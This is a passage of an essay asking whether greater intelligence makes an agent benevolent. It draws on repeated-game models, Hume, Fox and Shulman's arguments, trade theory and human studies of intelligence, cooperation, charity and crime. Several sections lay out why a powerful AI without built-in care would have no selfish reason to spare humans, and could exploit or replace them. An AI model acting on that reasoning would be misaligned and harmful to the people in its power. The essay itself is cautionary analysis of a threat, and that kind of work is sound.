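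Hall's machine with no fixed lifespan would have a δ close to 1 and would pass this test easily. But foresight makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, each does best by defecting, however patient they are. Cooperation also breaks down if the players know which round will be the last. They will defect in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

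### Whether intelligence helps people cooperate

Students at universities with higher test scores seem to cooperate more. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average score on the SAT, an American college admission test. The result held up under various checks, but it compares whole student bodies, which may differ in wealth or in how much students trust each other. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel tested the players themselves with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. A pair's average score helped predict whether both would cooperate, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

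The best evidence comes from experiments that sorted people by intelligence before they played. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 people at the University of Warwick for a series of experiments, some of which sorted them by intelligence and others by personality. In the intelligence experiments, students took the Raven test and returned on another day to play with people who had similar scores. Nobody told them how the groups were formed. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing again, and when a game ended everyone moved to a new partner.

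Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent. Much of the gap arose because low scorers more often defected straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units but ended a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which someone can state a rule correctly but fails to apply it. If anything, the high scorers were less forgiving, as they were more likely to answer a defection with a defection.

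The difference largely vanished in games without a temptation to cheat. In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt a stag get 48 each, a player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag, and both groups soon cooperated and kept cooperating. In the Battle of the Sexes, players earn something only if they coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. Both groups coordinated about equally often, although high scorers were better at taking turns getting their preferred outcome. When Proto and colleagues changed this game so that players could agree on a compromise but gain a little by breaking it, high scorers again did better. Intelligence seems to have helped most when players had to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

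High scorers also stopped cooperating when it became riskier. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. Cooperation could still have been worthwhile. With these payoffs, a player who betrays a partner who then never cooperates again gains 2 units once and loses 23 in every later round, so cooperating with such a partner is better whenever the chance of another round is above 8 per cent. But a player doesn't know whether her partner will cooperate at all. At a 75 per cent chance of continuing, starting with cooperation and punishing defection beats constant defection if at least 16 per cent of partners do the same. At 50 per cent, the figure rises to about 38 per cent.

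None of this suggests that the high scorers cared more about their partners. Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, and found no significant difference between the groups. Groups high in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 per cent more in the first round, before players had learned about each other, but most of their advantage later faded. The intelligent groups started level with the others and pulled ahead with experience, as we would expect if intelligence helps people learn which choices earn them more and stick to them.

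#### Mixed groups

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), a follow-up study of 214 people in Heidelberg, compared mixed groups with groups sorted by intelligence score. The mixed groups cooperated more and earned more on average. Low scorers benefited from mixing, apparently because they learned to cooperate from the others, while high scorers did worse than they would have among themselves. In the first 20 games, the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 per cent more often than the mixed groups, and the low-scoring groups about 22 per cent less often. The mixed groups later caught up with the high-scoring groups, but the low-scoring groups stayed behind.

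High scorers also played more harshly in mixed groups, where they were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected than when they played only with other high scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players make more mistakes in carrying out their strategies, and harsher strategies do better against players who make many mistakes.

The players in these mixed groups did not know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told some players roughly how their own score compared with their partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, high scorers then cooperated less, and low scorers more often cooperated while their partner defected. In one version of the Battle of the Sexes, where the less favoured player still got 25 units, high scorers tried to force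 the outcome they preferred. When the less favoured player got only 12, high scorers were more willing to give way. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that high scorers expected more resistance when their partners had more to lose. These results are discouraging because a superintelligence would presumably know that its partners were less intelligent.

In all these experiments, however, the less intelligent players had exactly as much power as the others, with the same choices and the same payoffs. Even the lowest scorer could reduce the highest scorer's payoff by 23 units a round by refusing to cooperate. People facing a superintelligent machine might have no such power over it.

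### When one player cannot hit back

Return to the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that one player is much stronger than the other. If the stronger player defects, the victim can inflict only a fraction k of the normal loss. The loss in each later round is then 2k points instead of 2. Betrayal still gains 2 points now, so cooperation pays only if

2kδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + k).

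The last column below shows how long the relationship would have to last on average if δ were simply the chance of another round.

| Share of the normal loss the victim can inflict (k) | Weight on the next round needed for cooperation | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 0 | Unreachable | None is enough |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows what k would be for people facing a superintelligence. But in the model, patience can make up for a good deal of weakness. A machine with a δ of 0.999 would have reason to cooperate with people who could inflict only a thousandth of the normal loss. Hall's point about long-lived machines therefore has some force, as long as people can still harm the machine or withhold something it wants. If they can do neither, no amount of patience gives it a selfish reason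 to cooperate.

The model may also be too optimistic because it fixes the gain from betrayal at 2 points, and a strong player may be able to take much more. If betrayal gained 20 points, the required weight would be about 0.91 even against a victim who could retaliate in full. Some betrayals also bring repeated gains. Someone who seizes a farm can harvest it every year, so a patient thief has more reason to seize it than an impatient one.

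In human societies, weak people often have stronger people to protect them. The widower could not punish the con artist himself, but the police could, and her reputation might suffer. For her, k includes everything that anyone might do on his behalf. A superintelligence might also treat people well if equally powerful machines protected us. It would then have a selfish reason to behave well, but only because the other machines were already benevolent or had some other interest in protecting us.

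#### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume considered the extreme case in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among us that was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not owe them justice. They could have no rights or property against us, would keep their possessions only with our permission, and would be protected only by our compassion.

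This follows from Hume's view that justice exists because it is useful, and that it is useful only among beings who are roughly equal. Many later philosophers have rejected that view and argued that we also owe justice to the weak. But their claim is about what is right, and a selfish agent would still need a motive to comply. In both Hume's account and the model, self-interest alone gives the strong no reason to respect those who can neither harm nor help them.

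Hume believed that humans are naturally sympathetic, so the weaker creatures he imagined would at least have had that in their favour. But he knew sympathy could fail. He says that people already have this kind of power over animals, and that Europeans were so much more powerful than the native peoples of America that they came to see them in the same way and abandoned both justice and humanity. If compassion failed so badly between humans, it would be unwise to rely on it in a machine unless someone had found a way to put it there.

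### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways greater intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well: it might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring it about.

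In the repeated game, agents cooperate because it is useful to them. People do this when they hope for something in return, want a good reputation or fear punishment. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox edited in 2012, says that an AI would have these reasons only while humans were roughly its equals in power. As the calculation above shows, a patient AI can have them even when power is quite unequal. But the entry is right about an AI so powerful that human rewards and punishments make no difference to it.

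A lasting disposition could protect people for longer. Suppose an employer can tell whether a job applicant is honest or only behaves honestly when watched. The applicant then has a selfish reason to become honest, and if the change is permanent, she will stay honest when nobody can check. The paperclip maximiser that Miller and colleagues described does something similar when it rewrites its goals. This protects people only if they can tell what the machine's dispositions are while they still have power over it, and if the new disposition lasts after it stops being useful to the machine.

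A machine might also begin by helping people for its own advantage and end up caring about them. This happens to humans, as when a man joins a choir to make business contacts and after a few years cares deeply about the other singers. The LessWrong entry credits Kant with describing a moral shift of this kind, but considers it unlikely in a powerful AI for the reason Häggström also gives, that agents tend to protect their present goals. Even if a machine's goals can drift, it is hard to see why they would drift towards caring about us once we are no longer useful to it.

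#### Horses, and Cannon's replies

In a talk on the same subject, Fox used horses to illustrate the limits of usefulness. People fed, stabled and doctored horses for thousands of years because they needed them for transport, farming and war. When engines could do the same work more cheaply, most working horses lost their value to their owners, and many went to slaughter. The horses were as capable as before and had done nothing to provoke their owners.

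The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) responded to the talk in a blog post, *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). He agrees with Fox that nobody should count on benevolence to appear by itself and that designers should work carefully to build it in, but he questions several of the arguments.

He first points to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, which suggests to him that Fox took too narrow a view of how humans treat animals. The movement shows that people can come to care about creatures that have no power over them. But its members campaign for animals that will never repay them, so it is not evidence that kindness to the weak is useful to the strong. It supports the hope that intelligent agents, at least human ones, might come to value others' welfare for its own sake. It remains an open question how much the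 movement has achieved relative to the number of animals that people now farm.

Cannon also wonders whether a superintelligence with a simple goal, such as winning at chess, making money or curing cancer, might defeat itself by destroying the conditions that made the goal possible. He doubts that such a machine would deserve to be called superintelligent. This is a reasonable point about money, which is worthless if nobody is left to accept it, but it doesn't apply to making paperclips, which doesn't require people. Even a goal that requires people need not require that they live well. A machine that had to keep winning chess games against humans could meet its goal by keeping a few players captive.

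Fox claims that a superintelligence would not learn to adjust its goals towards benevolence. Cannon replies that animals and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the situation. An intelligence that could not do this might not count as superintelligent. Cannon is probably right that a capable machine would be flexible. But, like the man torn between ambition and guilt, it could settle a conflict between its goals by dropping the kinder one.

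Cannon's most ambitious suggestion is that a superintelligence without benevolence might not survive for long, because it would face the same evolutionary pressures that made humans more benevolent. Those pressures came largely from other humans, who could refuse to share food with a cheat or drive him out of the group. A machine might face similar pressure from machines of similar strength and learn to cooperate with them, but it would face little from humans. Cannon himself warns against confusing benevolence in general with the survival of humanity.

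### Whether trade protects the weaker party

Some people would reply that the strong always have a reason to keep the weak around, because they can trade with them. In Hall's example, a skilled worker saves half an hour a day by trading twelve widgets for Joe's eight doohickeys. If machines could gain from trading with people in the same way, a superintelligence that killed us would lose those gains.

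The law of comparative advantage is sound, but it compares trading with leaving each other alone, and a much stronger party has other options. In Hall's example, the skilled worker saves half an hour by trading twelve widgets, which take him an hour and a half to make, for eight doohickeys, which would take him two hours. If he could set the terms, he would offer barely more than eight widgets, since Joe could make eight widgets in the time he spends on the doohickeys. If he could take the doohickeys by force, he would give nothing in return. If he could use Joe's food, space and tools to support a second worker as skilled as himself, he would gain that worker's entire day.

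| What the skilled worker does | What he gains each day |
|---|---|
| Trades twelve widgets for eight doohickeys | Half an hour |
| Dictates the lowest price Joe would accept | Nearly one hour |
| Takes the doohickeys without paying | Two hours, less the cost of forcing Joe to work |
| Replaces Joe with a worker as skilled as himself | Eight hours, less any extra cost of keeping the new worker |

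In this example, replacing Joe is worth up to sixteen times as much as trading with him. If removing him and installing the new worker took 100 hours, the skilled worker would recover that time within two weeks, because he would be seven and a half hours better off each day than if he had kept trading. Human employers usually can't do this, because skilled workers are scarce, take decades to raise and don't belong to them, and because killing Joe is a crime. A machine might be able to copy itself in minutes and run the copies on whatever hardware and energy it could get.

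A patient machine would prefer trade to plunder if it could only take what people had already made, because trade goes on indefinitely while plunder happens only once. But if the machine could replace people, the replacement would also go on producing indefinitely, and patience increases the value of that production too.

Trade also takes time to arrange. If the exchange with Joe took more than half an hour a day to set up, the skilled worker would do better to ignore him. A machine that thought thousands of times faster than we do might finish a job sooner by doing it alone than by explaining it to us and waiting. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. After engines became cheap, a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was often worth less than the hay it ate.

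The protection that trade offers people therefore depends on how hard they are to replace. An AI that relied on human workers to build its chips and run its power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive and willing to work, even if it cared nothing for them. That reason would weaken with each job that machines could do more cheaply, and it would never have protected people who could not work at all.

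## Intelligence, generosity and crime in human studies

People who can neither threaten a stronger party nor offer it anything have to hope that it cares about them. Studies can show whether intelligent people are kinder to those in that position, or at least whether they do more for others in general. The most encouraging results come from Swedish government records.

### Charity, voting and cars in Sweden

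Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, studied 1.2 million Swedes, almost all of them men born between 1951 and 1979. Sweden required these men to enlist for military service at 18 or 19, and more than 90 per cent of each year's men took tests of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability at enlistment. They had a reason to try hard, because better scores led to more attractive positions. Scores ranged from 1, for an IQ below about 76, to 9, for an IQ above about 126.

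Elinder and Erixson then used official records to see what the men did decades later. Tax records showed whether a man had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Electoral rolls showed whether he had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and the vehicle register showed whether his household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity. Many earlier studies had asked people about their good deeds, which people tend to exaggerate. The charities reported the gifts to the tax agency themselves, so clever men could not appear more generous just by being better at claiming tax relief.

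Higher scorers were more likely to donate, vote and have an eco-friendly car. In an earlier working paper, Elinder and Erixson reported that men with the top mark were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the lowest, more than three times as likely to vote and almost twice as likely to have such a car. The logical and verbal tests, which are the best measures of general intelligence, predicted these behaviours better than the spatial and technical tests.

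The table shows how much more common each behaviour was among men who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher. The percentages are relative, so a 40 per cent increase on a rate of 18 per cent gives about 25 per cent. The results for all men are the published ones, from Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*. The twin results and the figures behind the approximate base rates come from the working paper.

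| Behaviour | Share of men who did it | Increase per standard deviation, all men | Increase per standard deviation, between twin brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | About 18% | 40% | 26% |
| Voted in the 2009 European election | About 42% | 31% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car in the household | About 12% | 14% | 13% |

About 3,000 women had also taken the tests. Among them, the working paper found a 22 per cent increase for charity and a 16 per cent increase for voting, but no clear difference for cars. These women had volunteered to enlist, so they may not resemble Swedish women in general.

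#### What twins rule out

Upbringing could easily produce this kind of link. Clever boys tend to have clever and prosperous parents, who may take them to vote and give them money to donate. They are also less likely to grow up around lead or polluted air, which can harm a developing brain and might affect behaviour too.

Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twin brothers, using 5,890 pairs in the working paper and 5,786 in the published article. Twin brothers had the same parents, grew up in the same home and probably went to the same school. If the twins with higher marks donate more often than their brothers, their parents' money or example cannot be the reason. In about 70 per cent of the pairs, the brothers' marks differed by at least one point.

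The links weakened but did not disappear. The estimate fell by more than a third for charity and by nearly two-thirds for voting. The estimate for cars hardly changed, but it was never very precise. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that the difference in car ownership between twins was not statistically significant in the published article, so chance could plausibly explain it.

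Comparing twin brothers controls only for what they share. Many of the pairs must have been fraternal twins, who share on average only half of their variable genes, so a gene that made one brother both cleverer and kinder could still produce the link. So could an experience that only one of them had, such as a head injury or an inspiring teacher. Elinder and Erixson could adjust for some personality differences, because a psychologist had rated each man's emotional stability, persistence, sociability and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings did not help predict any of the three behaviours once the men's test scores were known. But the registers contained no measure of empathy, and Elinder and Erixson accept that they have not proved cause and effect.

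Income explained almost none of the tendency of more intelligent men to give more. In the published article, education explained some of the relationship, but most of it remained. In the working paper, education, income, marriage and children together made little difference. The twin results are therefore good evidence that intelligence, or something closely tied to it, leads people to give and vote more.

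#### Caring more or coping better

Elinder and Erixson do not claim that any of the three behaviours is mainly altruistic. A voter may want lower taxes for himself, and the buyer of an ethanol car may just like the car. Charity is the most relevant of the three, because the approved organisations helped people in economic need or promoted research, and a poor family cannot repay a stranger. But Elinder and Erixson counted a man as a donor even if he gave only $20 once in four years. They found similar patterns when they used the amount given instead, so the low threshold does not seem to have created the link.

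A more serious problem is that intelligence helps people carry out good intentions as well as form them. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving* (Elinder, 2019), a project page that also covers Elinder's later work, reports that Swedes with higher test scores got vaccinated against Covid-19 sooner, and the difference again appeared between twin brothers. The gap almost closed when people received a pre-booked appointment, so most low scorers were apparently willing to be vaccinated and had been held up by the decision or the booking. Although vaccination partly protects other people, the gap is therefore poor evidence that higher scorers cared more about infecting others.

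Charity might work the same way. Setting up a monthly donation takes a little organisation, and many people who mean to do it never do. The tax register also left out small and anonymous gifts, so someone who gave only coins to street collections might have counted as giving nothing. Lower scorers may also help in ways that no register covers, such as looking after a neighbour's children.

Elinder and Erixson have some evidence that motives differ too. In a survey of 581 of the men, those who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher in altruism. The difference is small and based on self-ratings, but it is in the same direction as the pattern in the register data.

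### Giving money away in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers control how much people give up by being kind and what they can gain in return. In the *dictator game*, one player divides some money between herself and a stranger, who has to accept the division and never gets a turn. Both players are anonymous. This game is a better model of unequal power than the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the other player can retaliate. Even in repeated games, intelligence does not seem to make people more cooperative at the start. *Intelligence and strategy choice* (2025), a replication of work by Proto and colleagues, again found no link between intelligence and cooperation in the first round.

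The results of one-off games conflict. In the working paper, Elinder and Erixson list three studies in which more intelligent players were more generous, two that found no link and four in which they were less generous. One of the four, by Kanazawa and Fontaine, found that intelligent people defected more in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is a selfish player's best choice. Elinder and Erixson say that an experiment by Brandstätter and Güth found no link, but Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, say it found a negative one. Elinder and Erixson also describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, but those with higher university grades gave less.

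#### Cheap and costly kindness

Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara's own experiment helps explain this. In it, 98 students in Rome played the dictator in 24 situations and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test measures whether someone stops to check a first thought, which is related to intelligence but not the same as it. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara called students reflective if they got at least two answers right and impulsive if they gave at least two of the tempting answers.

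When giving reduced the dictator's own payment, reflective students were less generous than impulsive students, giving away 7.9 per cent of the amount available compared with 11.5 per cent. When the dictator's payment was fixed and she decided only how much the other person got, the reflective students were more generous, giving 74 per cent compared with 64 per cent. When both payments rose together, both groups gave about 95 per cent.

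*The cognitive basis of social behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015) found something similar with simpler choices. In the first study, 150 students in California made four decisions about how much they and another student would receive. They also took the Raven test and a longer version of the reflection test.

| Kinder option | Less kind option | What kindness costs | Share who chose it | More reflective students |
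|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 each | $2 for me, $1 for the other | Nothing | 86% | Chose it more often |
| $2 for me, $4 for the other | $2 each | Nothing | 58% | Chose it more often |
| $3 for me, $5 for the other | $2 each | Nothing, and I gain $1 | 69% | Chose it more often |
| $2 each | $3 for me, $1 for the other | $1 | 23% | No clear difference |

The gap was widest when students could give a stranger an extra $2 at no cost to themselves. Nearly 80 per cent of those with above-average reflection scores did so, compared with about 42 per cent of the rest. Many of the less reflective students apparently disliked seeing someone else end up with more than they had. But when it cost a dollar to give the other student a dollar, reflection made no detectable difference. In a second study, with 158 students in Madrid, the more reflective students were less likely to make strongly altruistic choices.

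The Raven test is the closest thing in these experiments to a measure of intelligence. Students with higher Raven scores were more often kind in two of the free choices, but this link disappeared once Corgnet and colleagues accounted for reflection scores. The habit of checking one's first reaction seems to have mattered more than the ability to solve hard puzzles.

Reflective people are less spiteful, which is some comfort. A superintelligence that resembled them would not harm us out of envy, and it would help us when doing so didn't interfere with its own goals. But sometimes it would interfere. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would make fewer paperclips if it spared even one person.

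#### Habits of kindness

Corgnet and colleagues also describe an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand that suggests why reflection might weaken costly kindness. Some participants first played repeated games in which cooperation paid, and others played repeated games in which it did not. Everyone then played games in which they met each partner only once and lost money by being kind. People who had first played the games that rewarded cooperation were kinder in the new ones, as if they had formed a habit. But this happened only among people with low reflection scores, presumably because the reflective players noticed that the rules had changed.

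The theory behind this experiment is that most people learn to cooperate because it usually benefits them in daily life, and then keep cooperating out of habit when it doesn't. Corgnet and colleagues list several other experiments that contradict this theory. If it is even partly right, though, some human decency towards people who cannot retaliate is a habit carried over from situations where it is useful. A more intelligent agent might be better at spotting when it could safely drop the habit.

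Millet and Dewitte, who found that more intelligent players were more generous, offer a kinder explanation. They suggest that generosity is a *costly signal*, which shows other people that the giver is trustworthy and can afford to give. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, add that intelligent people are better at seeing the long-term benefits of such a reputation. This explanation has a similar weakness because, if it is right, intelligent people's generosity depends on an audience whose opinion matters to them.

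Guo and colleagues gave the Raven test to 759 Chinese students and asked how often they helped relatives, friends and strangers. Intelligence correlated with self-reported altruism at 0.29, and empathy accounted for more than a quarter of the link. But the link was positive only among students who scored low on a scale of mindfulness (attention to the present moment). Among high scorers, more intelligent students reported less altruism. The students described themselves for course credit, and more intelligent students may be more aware of which answers sound good.

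#### Weighing the games against the registers

The results from the games and the Swedish registers are more compatible than they seem. A correlation in a sample of 100 people can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction by chance. If the true correlation were 0.1, some experiments of this size would find a positive link, some no link and some a negative one, which is roughly what they have found. University students also differ less in intelligence than the whole population, which makes any link harder to detect.

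The recipients also differ. In most of these games, the stranger is another student who is about as well off as the dictator and has done nothing to earn the money, so keeping it is not very unkind. Someone who gives to a charity for the poor has more reason to believe the money will do good, and intelligent people may be more easily persuaded by that reason than by the rules of a game.

The registers are therefore the better guide to ordinary life, and they indicate that intelligent people do more for others there. The games are more useful for showing what happens when kindness means a real loss for the giver and nobody can repay or punish them. That situation is closer to the one people would face with a superintelligence, and the experiments give no good evidence that intelligence makes people kinder in it.

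### Crime

Hall was right that criminals tend to be less intelligent. Elinder and Erixson cite several studies that found more antisocial behaviour, including crime, among people with lower intelligence. One of these, by Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), used the same Swedish enlistment tests and examined whether family background explained the association between intelligence and crime. It is less clear what this tendency shows about benevolence.

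Official records could exaggerate the link between low test scores and crime, because they list only convictions, and a clever thief may avoid conviction by planning better or explaining the missing money more convincingly. Suppose 10 per cent of high-scoring workers and 10 per cent of low-scoring workers steal from their employers. If half of the low-scoring thieves are convicted but only a quarter of the high-scoring ones, the records will show twice the rate of theft among low scorers, even though the two groups are equally dishonest. Researchers can instead ask people about their own offences, but offenders may lie.

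Social background also makes it hard to tell whether low intelligence leads to crime. A boy who grows up in a poor district may go to a bad school, absorb lead from old pipes and make friends with older boys who steal. These influences could lower his test scores and make him more likely to end up in court, even if neither outcome causes the other. Comparing brothers controls for some of these influences, as it does in the study of charity.

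Low intelligence could also lead to crime by worsening a person's prospects. Someone who does badly at school will probably earn less from honest work, and so has less to lose by going to prison. Intelligence would then have a real effect on crime, but it would work by changing the person's incentives. With a secure job and a comfortable house, the same person might obey the law as reliably as anyone else.

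Most ordinary crimes are also against the offender's own interest, since they bring a small gain now and risk a large loss later. Proto and colleagues found that people with high intelligence scores were better at giving up such gains in repeated games, and they may avoid shoplifting for the same reason. Someone who doesn't steal from a shop may respect the owner or may just be afraid of getting caught. Conviction rates are therefore evidence of how intelligent people treat victims whom the police protect, but very weak evidence of how they would treat someone whom nobody protects.

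### Stated moral values

*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) found that more intelligent people expressed weaker moral values, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence made people care more about morality. The study's 1,320 participants took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and filled in a questionnaire about six *moral foundations*, broad intuitions that some psychologists believe underlie moral judgement. The six are care for people who suffer, equality, proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve), loyalty, respect for authority and purity.

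More intelligent participants endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes the links as modest and nearly identical in the two samples, of 463 and 857 people. They also held for both men and women. Zakharin and Bates had set out four possibilities in advance: intelligence might have no effect, strengthen every foundation, weaken every foundation, or strengthen care and equality while weakening the rest. People who think intelligence leads to enlightened morality would probably have predicted the last, but the results fitted only the prediction that every foundation would be weaker.

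Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical people are less willing to accept their moral intuitions at face value. Another possible explanation is that people with lower test scores are more likely to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them. They would then seem to hold every value more strongly, including values that can conflict, such as equality and respect for authority. All six foundations moved together, which is consistent with this explanation.

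The questionnaire measured what people said about their values, not what they did. A woman who chooses her words carefully may rate compassion as only moderately important and still visit a lonely neighbour every Sunday, while a con artist could give it full marks. The Swedish results give some reason to expect such a gap between stated values and conduct, since people there with higher intelligence scores gave to charity more often. If both findings hold in both countries, more intelligent people say that care matters less to them but are more likely to give.

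Other research on attitudes is more favorable to intelligent people. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, an analysis of two British surveys with 15,874 participants in total, found that children with lower general intelligence expressed more racism as adults. Conservative ideology accounted for most of the link. This need not conflict with Zakharin and Bates's findings. Someone who doubts her moral intuitions may doubt both the feeling that she should put her own group first, which can support prejudice, and the feeling that she ought to help others. Whether she becomes a better person would depend on which feeling she gives up.

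### How upbringing changes the link

If the upbringing version of the claim is right, intelligence should do more good in people who had a good start. Research on trust gives this some support. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* describes work in which more intelligent people were more likely to say they trusted others. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that the link was only about half as strong among people from disadvantaged backgrounds. It was also much weaker in poorer countries than in rich ones.

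Trusting people is different from being kind to them, but the finding suggests how intelligence and experience might combine. Two equally bright children can both learn accurately from the people around them, yet the one in a safe town learns that most people keep their promises, while the one who lives among thieves and corrupt officials learns that they often don't.

Education seems to matter in a similar way for some attitudes. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that people with higher childhood test scores tended to become more socially progressive adults, but this depended heavily on whether they went to college. Intelligence alone therefore did not decide which views people came to hold. Progressive views are also not the same as good ones, and a conservative reader may see the shift as a change for the worse.

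Genes and families both seem to influence who helps others. *Learning to give* compared siblings in a long-running Wisconsin study, using genetic scores that predict how long people stay in education. People with higher scores were more likely to have given blood and donated to charity. The analysis also found signs that shared upbringing contributes to the link between education and helping.

Schools may not be able to teach clever children to be good. In the 1950s and 1960s, Sweden gradually introduced longer compulsory schooling with more emphasis on raising generous, tolerant and democratic citizens. Elinder reports that this did not make pupils more generous to charity than the old schools had, or more likely to vote or give blood. The old schools may already have taught much of what the reformers wanted. Still, the result suggests that putting good values in the curriculum does not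 guarantee that pupils will adopt them. It also makes the upbringing version harder to apply, because upbringing may matter without anyone knowing which parts of it make people more ethical.

### What a modest correlation predicts

Even if intelligence does make people more prosocial, it says little about any particular person. Suppose that the two traits correlate at 0.2 and that both follow a bell curve. Consider a woman whose intelligence is two standard deviations above average, which means an IQ of 130 and puts her in roughly the top 2 per cent. Our best guess is that her prosociality is

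0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average.

But people with her IQ differ from each other almost as much as people in general do. The spread of prosociality among them is

√(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98 standard deviations.

To be less prosocial than the average member of the population, she would have to be more than 0.4 standard deviations below the typical person with her IQ. The standard deviation among people with her IQ is 0.98, so she would have to be more than 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41, of their standard deviations below their average. In a bell curve, about 34 per cent of people are that far below average, so she has about a 34 per cent chance of being less prosocial than the population average, compared with 50 per cent for someone of average intelligence.

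The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, including two from the studies above. The last column shows how often the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also be the more prosocial.

| Correlation | Chance that someone with an IQ of 130 is below average in prosociality | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is more prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
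| 0.1 | 42% | 53% |
| 0.15 (roughly the Swedish altruism survey) | 38% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.29 (the Chinese students) | 27% | 59% |

A correlation of 0.2 can still be useful when dealing with large numbers of people. A charity that sent letters to 100,000 people with high test scores would probably raise noticeably more than one that wrote to 100,000 people chosen at random. But someone who had to give a stranger complete power over her life would learn very little from his IQ, and much more from how he had treated people who were in his power before.

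### Beyond the human range

We have no reason to believe the results of applying the same formula to a superintelligence, which would presumably be much more than two standard deviations above the human average, even though the arithmetic is correct. At a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives an agent ten standard deviations above average in intelligence an expected prosociality two standard deviations above average, and only about a 2 per cent chance of being less prosocial than the average person.

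Trends that hold within a range often fail outside it, and the Swedish results cannot continue in a straight line. In the working paper, each standard deviation of intelligence added 12.8 percentage points to a voting rate of about 42 per cent. At that pace, the predicted rate would pass 100 per cent at about 4.5 standard deviations above average. The trend must change somewhere, but the data can't show where or in which direction, because the highest mark covers everyone with an IQ above about 126.

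The IQ scale also stops being meaningful far above the human range. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of them. An IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, a rank that would require far more people than have ever lived. A machine's IQ of 250 or 2,500 would therefore not correspond to anything the studies measured.

The most important difficulty is that these correlations come from people, who differ in intelligence but are roughly alike in most other ways. Erik and Lars may differ by two marks on a test, but both were looked after as babies, both feel bad when they see a child crying, and both learned Swedish manners. Greater intelligence may make Erik more generous only because he already has such feelings. A machine might be far more intelligent than Erik and have none of those feelings, so the correlation among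 Swedish men would not apply to it.

The people in these studies also differ little in power. Even the most intelligent man in the Swedish registers could be arrested, fired or left by his wife. Nobody in the data was as independent of other people as a superintelligence might be, so the data cannot show how intelligence affects an agent with that independence.

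## Able people who do wrong

Even if intelligent people behave better on average, many still behave badly. Suppose the manager of a nursing home can earn a bonus by cutting the night staff from four to two. To do the right thing, she has to notice that the cut could hurt the residents and judge that this matters more than the savings. She also has to care enough to want to refuse, and then refuse while her boss presses her to agree. The psychologist James Rest similarly divided moral conduct into four components, which *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, lists as sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and character.

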